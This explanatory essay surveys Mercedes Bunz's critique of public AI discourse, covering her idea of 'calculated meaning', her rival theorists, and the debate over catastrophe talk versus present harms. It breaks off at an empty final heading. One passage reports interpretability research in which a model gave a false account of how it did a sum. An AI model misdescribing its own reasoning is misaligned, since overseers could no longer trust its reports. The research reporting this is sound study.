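# Mercedes Bunz's critique of public discourse about artificial intelligence

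## Who is Mercedes Bunz, and what does she say public debate about AI gets wrong?

Mercedes Bunz is a German media scholar and Professor of Digital Culture and Society at King's College London, where she studies how digital technology changes knowledge and, with it, power. She argues that in the public debate on artificial intelligence (AI), both the people who promise riches from it and the people who fear it will take over mistakenly talk about it as a single thing, rather like a human being. She thinks the changes that need explaining are in what counts as knowledge and who can supply it, how people interpret words and images produced by calculation, and how they communicate with machines and through them. She has developed this argument across several works since 2012, some of them with co-authors.

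Before turning to AI, Bunz studied philosophy, art history and media and wrote her thesis on the history of the internet, according to her speaker biography at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. Her author note at meson press, an open-access publisher she co-founded, says she moved to London in 2009 as the Guardian's technology reporter. She gave evidence on AI to a House of Lords committee in 2017, joined the Department of Digital Humanities at King's College London in September 2018 and became a professor there in 2022.

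Bunz shares her objection to treating AI as one thing with Lucy Suchman, a scholar of science and technology. Claudia Aradau, who works on international politics, and Bunz adopted it from Suchman in *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* (2022), an essay on left-wing critiques of AI. Suchman deliberately defines "AI" plainly, as a cover term for a range of techniques for processing and analysing data. Aradau and Bunz add that talk of an AI takeover depends on forgetting this, because a "thing" could perhaps take over but a range of techniques cannot.

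### The terms

Most of what newspapers now call AI relies on machine learning, in which engineers build a program by fitting a statistical model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. This training data can be text, images or other records. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

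According to Aradau and Bunz, older programs struggled with ambiguity about what a sentence meant or a picture showed. The newer method runs large amounts of data through a network of nodes and infers a model from the statistical correlations. These programs still made errors, but they classified words and images more successfully than any before them. Bunz calls this "the calculation of meaning", which is also the title of her 2019 paper.

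General AI would be able to do the full range of tasks that humans can, not just one narrow task. Aradau and Bunz wrote in spring 2022 that AI had no such generality, though they added that some would say "yet". ChatGPT came out that November, and it has been harder to distinguish narrow AI from general AI since a single model began to translate, write programs and answer legal questions.

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause catastrophic harm. Aradau and Bunz, who use Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) as their example, think this debate distracts from the present. Bunz is much closer to the AI ethics debate, which is about bias, surveillance, labour and accountability in AI systems already in use, such as the facial recognition that London's Metropolitan Police uses.

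### What algorithms do to experts

Bunz first wrote about the subject at length in *Die stille Revolution* (2012), a decade before ChatGPT. She asked what kind of social force digitalisation unleashes, and used "algorithm" loosely to mean whatever drives computers, search engines and databases. An updated English version, *The Silent Revolution*, came out in 2013 with a 2014 imprint.

Both editions open with a baseball report. Four students at Northwestern University in Illinois wrote a program called Stats Monkey in a joint project of the university's computer scientists and its journalism school. The program collected scores that were already online and ran them through a decision tree, a branching series of tests, to work out which players had mattered and how the game had gone. It then assembled a text from sentences that people had written beforehand, such as one for a team that takes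 an early lead and keeps it. One click could produce a short account of Michigan State's 3–0 win over Notre Dame, crediting the winning pitcher for his nine innings. Bunz found the prose bone-dry but informative. She was struck that a program had taken over a piece of storytelling, which only humans had done until then.

Stats Monkey used ready-made sentences, whereas a large language model learns to write from examples. Stats Monkey's method is now obsolete, but the conclusion Bunz drew from the program, that software would soon produce reports and summaries in nearly every office, looks much less daring than it did in 2012.

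The German edition explains more clearly why software that writes dull sports reports should worry a lawyer. Bunz borrows a distinction from sociology between the specialist, who has mastered one well-defined task, and the expert, who has an overview of a whole field and knows what its specialists know. The software produces overviews by gathering scattered facts and ordering them into a single picture, and a society that relies on expertise pays a great many people to do that.

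Bunz draws a comparison with the textile industry. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 doubled what a weaver could produce. Demand for yarn rose, and in 1764 the spinning jenny met this demand by letting one worker run eight spools at once, though nobody had announced an industrial revolution. Bunz sees the new programs as the jenny's successors, but they assist knowledge rather than automate labour, so this time the pressure would fall on well-paid work. She cites software that helped analyse 1.5 million legal documents for less than $100,000.

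It is less clear than Bunz makes it sound that experts will survive automation. In *The Need for a Dialogue with Technology*, an interview about the book, Bunz (2017) says that algorithms will change experts' areas of work but not replace them, because someone who knows the context must still judge what the search engine finds and someone must oversee the automated part. Yet a few lines earlier she says that software in the United States is already replacing lawyers who used to review documents, and the English edition refers to "armies" of them. The two statements are consistent if "the expert" means the profession rather than the people in it, or if document review never required expertise. Bunz does not say which she means, although the difference matters a great deal to junior lawyers.

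### Why the revolution was silent

Journalists from Russia to India reacted to the robot reporter with indignation. The students had meant to help local papers, which were losing their classified advertising. Cheap match reports would give the papers more pages to sell advertisements on and free reporters for better stories. In the German edition, Bunz points out that hardly any paid journalists covered these lower leagues anyway. She compares the reaction to that of the weavers who smashed machines, and asks whether the machines were really the threat. As far as anyone knows, she writes, machines have no interest in ruling over anything, because they have no interests at all. She accepts that technology forces its own logic on the people who use it, but argues that they can interpret that logic in many ways and cannot hand responsibility for what happens to a machine.

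This is the early form of her objection to treating AI as human-like. She argues that ever since machines could calculate, people have treated them as if they had earned the *sapiens* in *Homo sapiens*. She traces the habit to the Enlightenment, when Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to capture logical thought in an artificial language that a machine could process. The English edition adds the phrase "ghost in the machine", which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used to mock the idea that the mind is a separate thing inside the body that operates it. Bunz thinks it is a misconception to look for such a ghost inside a computer, which she sees as a tool that shifts the conditions of knowledge.

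"Silent" refers to politics. In the interview, Bunz complains that people rarely discuss what they want from digital technology as a society. They treat its "disruption" as an economic sensation, whereas historians of the printing press, for example, wrote about technology as a political force. When people do argue about it, they tend to be simply for or against, a pattern she says she found when analysing public talk about technology. Her example is Google in Germany, where opinion of the company was overwhelmingly negative, yet its share of searches in 2015 was 94.84 per cent, compared with 64 per cent in the United States. The figures show that people can be hostile to a company and still depend on it. Bunz concludes that criticism fails for lack of action, but the figures are weak evidence for this, because habit and the quality of rival search engines in each language also affect what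 people use.

Bunz is more balanced about the public sphere. The internet gave every member of the public a channel, and she credits it with important corrections to the reporting on the death of Michael Brown, the teenager killed in Ferguson, Missouri. The same openness makes each user easier to reach, which has led to mass surveillance and trolling. She also points out that although the internet's technical design favours no endpoint over another, so anyone can publish to anyone, its social effect is that a few endpoints have most of the connections and get nearly all the attention. Rules requiring equal treatment of data don't change that.

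Bunz recommends a "dialogue with technology" instead of being for or against it. The idea comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who saw humans and machines as an ensemble in which humans work among the machines rather than above them as their masters. In practice, it means learning what programs can and cannot do, though not necessarily learning to program.

### Machines that talk

The metaphor of dialogue could lead back to the mistake Bunz wants to avoid, because a dialogue seems to need two speakers. By the late 2010s the problem was no longer only a metaphor, because assistants such as Siri and Alexa had started to answer people aloud. Bunz and the media scholar Graham Meikle discussed such devices in "Speaking Things", a chapter of *The Internet of Things* (2018), their book on what happens when networked objects become media. *Communication* (Bialski, Brunton and Bunz,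 2019) takes up the wider subject, with Finn Brunton writing about machines that exchange signals with one another, Paula Bialski about programmers who review each other's code, and Bunz about machines that address people.

Her chapter starts with everyday cases, such as a car that tells its driver to fasten the seat belt and a robotic vacuum cleaner that asks its owner to move it. A machine has begun to process language, she writes, but "we should not mistake it for a speaker". She also declines to call it a mere object, a means to an end. This fits the German book of 2012 better than the English one, in which she talks of a tool. Following Hannah Arendt and Simondon, she treats technology as a situation that people and machines make together, and asks what position it puts the user in.

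For this she adapts the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser's idea of interpellation. In his example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street, and somebody turns round. By turning, the person accepts the role of someone who answers to the law. This role matters far more than the policeman's words. Bunz applies the idea to screens and asks what role they call on their users to take.

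Mercedes Bunz argues that designers and internet companies address adult users as very young children. Around 2010, designers began replacing icons that imitated leather and paper with flat shapes, big letters and bright colours. Internet companies adopted cartoon animals as mascots, which makers of cars or alcohol rarely did when they sold to adults. Google replaced its logo with playful drawings, called Doodles, 35 times in 2010 and 83 times in 2012. Bunz contrasts these examples with an electronics kit that the German company Braun redesigned from 1967 on. Braun meant the kit for teenagers, yet it looks more grown-up than Google's search engine for adults. The box shows a boy in a buttoned-up shirt bent over a soldering job.

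Bunz turns to computing history, which complicates the charge that Silicon Valley treats its customers as infants. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that small children reason by handling things, and that logic grows out of coordinated action and not only out of language. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with Piaget, helped to develop LOGO, a programming language with which children steered a drawing turtle. The computer scientist Alan Kay watched children use it and concluded that adults, too, could learn a computer by doing things to it. This insight shaped the graphical interface, whose windows and icons spared users from having to learn typed commands first. An interface that addresses users as children may invite them to experiment and so acquire a power of their own, or it may signal that there is nothing to understand and leave them only borrowing that power. Bunz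 argues that it often does both at once.

She offers no rule for telling the two apart beyond close attention to the particular case, and her evidence has gaps. Bunz chose the examples herself, and a reader could collect sober banking apps as counterexamples. Apart from the Doodles, she counts only the scenes in one Microsoft commercial, nine of which centre on children and twelve on adults. She also places children aged two to seven in Piaget's sensorimotor stage, which ends at about two, when she means the preoperational stage. Her argument survives this error because the path from Piaget through Papert to Kay doesn't depend on it, but the error makes it less clear which kind of child the screen is supposed to address.

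Her best cases are the ones in which people blame the machine. Three Japanese tourists in Australia followed their navigation system into the Pacific, because it showed a road to an island. They could have ignored it, or asked somebody. Supermarket checkouts in Britain announced an "unexpected item in bagging area" loudly enough to make an honest shopper feel like a thief. In neither case does Bunz find a machine with designs on anyone; she finds people who take their place in a situation that other people have built. (The checkouts, of which Tesco had twelve thousand by 2015, also sit awkwardly with her earlier forecast that automation would pass over low-paid work this time.)

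Most of the chapter concerns buttons, logos and short fixed announcements. The claim that nobody is speaking is harder to defend for a chatbot that can converse on any topic, and Bunz has since made such chatbots her main subject. According to King's College London's abstract for her June 2026 inaugural lecture, *Culture as Calculation*, she holds that the language of ChatGPT and similar systems is not simply human language that machines reproduce.

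## How can a machine calculate meaning without understanding as a human does?

Bunz first gave her answer in "The Calculation of Meaning", a September 2019 journal article, when most people knew machine learning as software that sorted, recommended or translated things. In the abstract, she observes that such systems had entered everyday life "without further ado" and sometimes delivered or replaced institutions' decisions. She asks whether people accepted them so quickly because of a misunderstanding. AI systems calculate meaning, and meaning has traditionally been handled by culture, so people may mistake the systems for a part of culture. The article is therefore subtitled "On the Misunderstanding of New Artificial Intelligence as Culture".

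### Engines and temples

Bunz takes her terms from Simondon's *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), a study of engines, turbines, telephones and other devices. She had explained what she valued in the book in her 2017 essay "Technology", which reappeared in Bunz, Khan and colleagues' *Aesthetics of New AI* (2020). Simondon compared a car engine of 1910 with one of his own time. The newer engine ran better because it fitted the rest of the car more tightly, but this also made it more dependent on the car. The older engine could also drive a fishing boat without breaking down. Simondon called this tightening "concretization".

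Bunz concludes that a device develops more through its relation to its surroundings than through serving human purposes, and she calls the logic of technology "alien" in this sense. She writes that people can neither control nor predict the technologies they invent, but she repeats the point from *The Silent Revolution* that people decide how to use them. For example, a mobile phone makes its owner reachable on a Sunday, but a boss has to turn that into weekend work. The same phone also lets someone support an elderly parent from a distance.

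A machine learning program also has to suit the setting where it is used. A program that finds tumours reliably in one hospital's scans may do badly at another hospital with different scanners and patients. Engineers would expect an engine's performance to vary with its conditions in the same way, and would test for it.

Simondon thought works of art differed from tools such as hammers, which work in any workshop. An "aesthetic object", such as a temple on a headland, extends the world at a particular place, so it is already integrated there. Bunz asks whether people mistakenly read AI systems as aesthetic objects, which would create the illusion that these systems are also integrated into the world.

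Suppose a lender's program labels an applicant unreliable because it has computed that the applicant's letter resembles earlier letters from people who did not repay. Because "unreliable" is an ordinary word, staff may take the label as the judgment of someone who has known reliable and unreliable people. If they understood how the program produced it, they would want to know whether those earlier borrowers were anything like the present ones. Bunz has drawn a similar practical lesson. According to the announcement of an online talk she gave for CREATE (2023), a research programme at the University of Amsterdam, her concept offers a way to begin discussing the "risky practice" of applying AI without rigorous laboratory tests.

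The misunderstanding is a plausible cause of the haste, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Lenders relied on numerical credit scores long before machines handled language well, and nobody mistook those scores for culture. People may accept an untested system simply because it is cheap and fast.

### Two numbers for a word

The calculation starts with which words appear near each other. *What Large Language Models Know*, from the University of Virginia School of Data Science, uses the whole of English Wikipedia as its example. For each word, a program records the words around it, for instance the two before and the two after. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs", the program records "quick", "brown", "jumped" and "over" for "fox". From a great many such records, a training procedure calculates a list of numbers for each word, called a vector, so that words with similar neighbours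 have similar numbers.

In an invented example, a program represents each word with only two numbers. The first measures how much the word has to do with water, and the second how much it has to do with money. "River" is (0.9, 0.1) and "loan" is (0.1, 0.9). "Bank", which can mean a riverside or a lender, is (0.5, 0.5).

If one draws each vector as an arrow on a graph, the angle between two arrows shows how alike the words are. The usual measure is the cosine of that angle. With positive numbers like these, the cosine runs from 0, for arrows at right angles, to 1, for arrows that point the same way. To calculate it, one multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by both arrows' lengths. For "bank" and "river", the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The arrows are about 0.71 and 0.91 long, so the cosine is 0.78. The cosine for "bank" and "loan" is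 also 0.78, so by this measure "bank" is no closer to one sense than to the other.

Now let "bank" appear in a sentence with "river", and average the two vectors. The result is (0.7, 0.3).

| Word | Vector | Similarity to "river" | Similarity to "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| "bank" averaged with "river" | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.49 |

A reader would say that the program picked the right sense of "bank", but nobody gave it a rule that the word has two senses, and it has no experience of water or money.

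Real models do this differently and on a far larger scale. A large language model uses thousands of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Training sets these numbers, so a single one rarely stands for one clear concept such as money. In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, the model keeps track of word order, whereas a plain average would make "the dog bit the man" identical to "the man bit the dog". For each word, it computes how much weight to give the words around it. It repeats this through many layers and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. Engineers then fine-tune the model with human feedback, as Kesting describes in *Large Language Models*.

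Bunz regards calculating meaning as a new technical ability. In the abstract of an October 2022 talk, published by the Cambridge research centre CRASSH (2022), she adds it to two older abilities, storing memory and transmitting meaning. A book stores the word "bank" and a telephone line transmits it, but neither determines which sense it has. Some theorists prefer not to speak of meaning here at all. Moritz Hiller, whom Kesting cites, proposes the name "syntactical models".

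### An intelligence that is not human

In a Goethe Annual Lecture in London in November 2022, Bunz described the ability to calculate meaning as a form of intelligence. According to the Goethe-Institut's summary, she explored how AI systems could transform culture by using their intelligence, "albeit not human intelligence", to assist people. She drew on several artists, including Memo Akten.

The summary lists no individual works, but Akten's *Learning to See* (2017) illustrates the idea well. A camera films a table of everyday objects, such as a cloth and some cables, and a neural network that Akten trained on pictures of the sea turns the live image into waves. When someone moves the cloth, the surf moves too. The network cannot register the cloth as something new, although a person who had only ever seen the sea would presumably notice something odd. Akten also meant the work as a comment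 on human viewers, who see through what they already know, so it is less clear evidence for a non-human intelligence than it first appears.

Once models could write fluent prose, the question moved from how machines recognise things to how people should read machine-written text. Readers usually ask what a writer meant, but with a language model's text it is unclear whether anyone meant anything. Bunz writes about such text in "Thinking Through Generated Writing", her chapter in Hannes Bajohr's collection *Thinking with AI* (2025). Bajohr's idea for the book was that scholars should think with AI as well as about it, and use its concepts to reconsider old questions about language and meaning.

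Bunz makes her argument about generated writing most clearly in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* (2026), whose title reverses J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words*. In her summary of the article, she separates calculated meaning from communicated meaning. The two can look alike on the page, but a language model derives meaning "from analyzing form alone", whereas things in the world play a part in communicated language. She therefore treats generated writing as a new mode of production, with its own strengths and need for care, rather than as a poor copy of human writing.

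Bunz starts from a book on fiction, Michael Riffaterre's *Fictional Truth* (1990). The rooms in a novel are not real, so the absence of real objects cannot be the only difference between machine text and human text. But a novelist knows what rooms are like and relies on readers who know it too.

Bunz also co-authored *Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers and Ahnert, 2026) with Cody Kommers, Ruth Ahnert and many others. The paper is about evaluating generative AI "as a cultural technology". This description need not be a retreat from the subtitle of her 2019 paper, since a cultural technology, such as the printing press, is not necessarily a cultural work itself.

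### Can form alone yield meaning?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks, sounds and pixels, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to bring about.

They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and cannot help.

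The octopus thought experiment has held up poorly as a forecast of behaviour. Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, an early language model, and got useless advice, but current models answer such questions sensibly. Their training data contain a good deal of advice about bears, whereas the octopus could learn only from two people's chatter. But the argument about what meaning is doesn't depend on that forecast, because if meaning is a relation to something outside language, a system without that relation could still give useful advice.

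Bunz agrees with Bender and Koller that the models work from form alone, but she still calls the result "meaning". The difference matters for research because if the output has no meaning, scholars can study only what readers project onto it, whereas if it has calculated meaning, the calculation itself is worth studying.

The Hedgehog Review (2023) reports that the computer scientist Christopher Manning defines meaning through the "network of connections between linguistic form and other things". For Manning, those other things can be objects in the world or other words. Someone who has never seen a shehnai but hears that it is a kind of Indian oboe knows part of what the word means. On this view, meaning comes in degrees, and a language model has some of it.

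Bunz draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam for support. He is best known on this subject for a thought experiment about a distant planet that is just like Earth, except that its lakes contain a different chemical instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets think and say the same things about "water", yet they are talking about different liquids. Putnam concluded that things help determine what words mean. The two planets' texts would be identical, so a model trained on either would learn the same vectors. This seems to confirm that the model's words are not connected to things.

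Putnam's argument can also work against Bunz. He pointed out that most people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they belong to a community that includes people who can. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this reasoning to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argued that a model's training data are more than bare shapes because people in contact with water wrote them, and that the model's words may be connected to water through those people. If they are right, generated writing is still indirectly connected to things in the world, and Bunz would have to show why the indirectness matters. It probably matters for noticing mistakes, since someone at a lake can check a sentence about the water.

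Some scholars in the humanities object to the search for a link between words and things. David Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, calls it logocentric, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, describe logocentrism as the idea that words are bound to a static meaning in the world. They also cite Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation, not the author's intention. Their own slogan is "Models make words, but people make meaning". This view suits poems better than emergencies, because bad advice about a bear will fail even if a reader finds meaning in it.

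### Communication without understanding

The sociologist Elena Esposito avoids the dispute by changing what counts as communication. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, she follows Niklas Luhmann in dropping the usual requirement that a thought, or part of one, pass from sender to receiver. She writes that readers of her article will not think what she thinks but will use her words to produce thoughts of their own, and that this is enough. An algorithm that does not think can therefore also be a partner in communication, provided that people can make information out of its contributions. She points out that translation programs improved once programmers stopped trying to teach them grammar and let them look for regularities in multilingual texts. The programs now translate Chinese although neither they nor their programmers know the language.

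Esposito and Bunz agree that machines work differently from humans and that this difference is not a defect. But Esposito places the chatbot inside communication, whereas Bunz separates calculation from communication. In the abstract of her 2026 article, Bunz calls for research on the "transactional border" that links the two. Esposito's definition is almost too broad, because people also get information from a weathervane. Esposito can reply that a weathervane does not answer someone's question in the terms they just used to ask it.

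The philosopher Sybille Krämer goes furthest in finding a use for the lack of understanding. In *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, she describes chatbots as blind to meaning and calls this blindness a productive force. People worked this way long before computers. Someone who multiplies on paper follows rules for moving digits and needn't think about quantities or know why the rules work. Krämer says mathematicians calculated with zero for centuries before George Boole's idea of an empty set gave the sign a suitable interpretation. Temporarily setting meaning aside lets people do things they could not do in their heads, and they interpret the result when they read it.

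Bunz wrongly states in her essay that a language model's vector space has as many axes as the model has parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but its word vectors had 12,288 numbers each, one for each axis. Her comparison with written arithmetic doesn't depend on this detail.

### When the reward is a correct proof

All these accounts mainly describe models fitted to human text, and Bunz explicitly limits her 2026 article to the first generation of transformer language models. AI companies have since used reinforcement learning heavily. In the version used for mathematics and programming, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The score can come from running the code or from a proof checker, which tests every step of a formal proof.

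On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?". The problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming vectors, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether, for every bounded operator on a certain standard kind of space, the space has a smaller part such that the operator maps every vector in that part to a vector in the same part. The part must be closed and contain more than the zero vector. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such part. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

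"Statistical relations among symbols" still describes part of what happens in such a model, which turns symbols into vectors and computes probabilities for the next symbol. But the phrase no longer explains why the output is good. No training text contained the solution, and being correct is different from resembling what people have written. Reinforcement learning can favour correctness directly, because an invalid proof receives no reward however mathematical it sounds. The result doesn't show how much this model owed to such training, but an account of today's models that omits it is incomplete.

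Bender and Koller's argument applies less widely here. One of their examples was a system trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub but never shown a program running. Reinforcement learning with a checker supplies what that system lacked, at least for formal languages, but it does not connect the word "river" with rivers. Esposito writes that algorithms process the information they find in data but cannot produce it on their own, which is hard to reconcile with a counterexample that nobody had before. Krämer's view holds up best. A proof checker helps produce new mathematics by manipulating signs without interpreting them, which is her point about arithmetic.

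Bunz's claim that machine intelligence differs in kind from human intelligence survives all of this, because a correct proof can come from a process quite unlike a mathematician's. The claim that calculation can never yield new knowledge is refuted, but Bunz does not make it in her summaries of her work. Readers may still infer such a limit from the phrase "words without things", since "without" suggests that machines lack something and so can only achieve so much. No achievement could count against her claim of a difference in kind, which is a weakness, and researchers have to look at how the models work inside to test it.

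In "Culture as Calculation", her inaugural lecture of 11 June 2026, Bunz drew on AI companies' work on safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to King's College London's abstract, she argued that the humanities, which focused on "symbolic culture" in the twentieth century, must now understand "vector culture". She also argued that efforts to control harmful outputs reveal something deeper about calculated language.

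Interpretability research gives Bunz's claim mixed support. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum while another calculated the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the standard school method, which it had not used. But they also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it often settled on possible rhymes before starting a line and then wrote towards one of them, as many human poets do.

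## Why does she think both the promises and the fears mislead?

In November 2021 more than 140 AI researchers signed a letter asking the German government to oppose autonomous weapons. They wrote that most AI researchers do not want to build weapons, and compared their field with chemistry and biology, where most scientists do not want to either. Aradau and Bunz begin their 2022 essay with this letter because they doubt that anyone can separate good AI from bad so neatly. Programs that recognise objects in pictures also find targets in video from military drones. Aradau and Bunz argue that a public that fears one spectacular use is less likely to notice how much science, business and the military already share.

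They object to the promise of riches for a similar reason. People who expect a fortune from AI also look to the future and overlook the many systems already in use.

### A catastrophe to come

Aradau and Bunz call talk of AI as a future disaster a "discourse of catastrophe". Their example is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about what could happen if machines came to exceed human abilities in nearly every field. They argue that such talk treats AI as one thing that could take over and plays down human agency. It also sets humans against machines as if all humans were on one side, which leaves out the people who have had to fight other people to count as fully human. It adds to the authority of the professionals who offer to guard the line between human and machine.

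They grant that this talk creates "a much-needed distrust" of AI, but their most important claim is that it always has "the effect of deterring any engagement in the present". While critics were thinking about a future catastrophe, companies developed real systems undisturbed, at least for a while, and programs built for narrow tasks became part of everyday infrastructure.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had similar worries. They thought that stories about superintelligence were important but might distract people from pressing issues. One expert, from the arts and humanities, praised the stories in Bostrom's book but warned that a risk that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one.

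The concession about distrust is hard to reconcile with the word "always". Someone who distrusts AI because of a frightening book may be more willing to object when the police buy facial recognition. Aradau and Bunz offer no evidence either way, although researchers have since tested parts of the claim.

### The promise of profit

Aradau and Bunz begin their case against hype with a gap between forecasts and results. Some forecasters expected AI to add trillions to the economy. They report that in a 2021 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, only 27 per cent of more than 1,500 business respondents said that AI contributed up to 5 per cent of earnings before interest and taxes. They add that even 5 per cent isn't much. The figure, as they word it, doesn't show how many companies earned more than that from AI.

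AI still attracted heavy investment, and companies raced to file patents. IBM held the most, with 5,538. Aradau and Bunz then show how this commercial race became a military one. A US national security commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, treated patents as a measure of rivalry with China. Its report mentions China 604 times in just over 700 pages. Aradau and Bunz argue that anyone determined to lead such a race has to ignore what the technology does to people.

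The survey came out before ChatGPT, so it does not show what companies earn from AI today. Aradau and Bunz's broader description of machine learning, as a means of production that also feeds speculation, does not depend on the survey.

Bunz also connects the fear of AI with finance, according to the undated show notes for *Mercedes Bunz: How Not To Be Governed (Like That)*, a podcast episode hosted by the cultural theorist Severin Matusek. The notes present her as arguing that AI is neither saviour nor devil, and that the fear of machines replacing human work masks a deeper anxiety about a financial system that is out of control. This is the notes' wording, and they give no evidence for the claim. Some of the fear may plausibly be about employers and investors, since a program does not dismiss anyone. But a translator who loses work to a cheaper program understands the situation correctly,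 and would have reason to worry even if the financial system were in good order.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Responding in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Bunz called the risk of AI going wrong "very real", because all AI systems, however impressive, suffer sudden collapses that are often hard to explain. She objected that the summit had mainly discussed long-term concerns while the government was already using AI in welfare benefits, social housing and migration, often without much transparency or risk assessment.

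The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said it was hard to regulate something without fully understanding it. Bunz found this interesting because the authorities were already testing these unfamiliar technologies on citizens, for instance in policing. She wanted the government to list every AI system in public use on a website open to all. She said the summit's declaration reminded companies of their responsibility for safety but gave them no framework, so businesses would end up following other countries' rules.

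Her example of harm was the exam regulator Ofqual's algorithm, which marked down disadvantaged students. Ofqual's statisticians had designed that formula without machine learning. Rainer Rehak, a Berlin computer scientist whose critique of public talk about AI is close to hers, warns against using the term so loosely. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) uses "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of applying it to almost anything digital. Her loose usage barely weakens her proposal, since a public list would be just as useful for simple formulas.

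Peta Masters, a colleague from the university's science and engineering faculty, suspected the companies of exaggerating both what their products could do and how dangerous they were, to stay in charge of future decisions.

### Does fear of the future crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

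One group of participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

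The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the catastrophe headlines, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
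| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If catastrophe talk distracted people, the last three rows should show clear falls. The only clear fall is 0.42, in the second experiment. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment, where all groups also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

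This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not push bias or job losses out of people's minds. But participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, so it cannot show what years of such coverage do. It also does not settle whether talk of catastrophe deters people from acting. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI, which is a closer measure of engagement, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

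The deterrence claim gets some unexpected support from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want stronger AI governance. They found that campaigns centred on human extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and find nothing in the message that connects with their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. But the lack of mobilisation does not show that the campaigns deterred people, which would mean leaving them less active than if they had heard nothing.

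Funding and policy are a separate matter, because a minister can neglect present harms that voters still care about. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this part of the dispute as unresolved and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at laws and institutions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found largely unsupported the charge that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also point to continued funding for AI ethics organisations. In August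 2023, for example, a few months after newspapers widely reported warnings of extinction, the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

These examples show that politicians and donors were still paying attention to present harms in 2024, though they might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of those colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

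The summit, Bunz's own example, is better evidence of distraction than the American laws. Three of its four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that national governments and existing international bodies could deal with bias and job losses. That would have been a good answer if Britain had had a national framework, but Bunz complained that it did not.

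### Goals without minds

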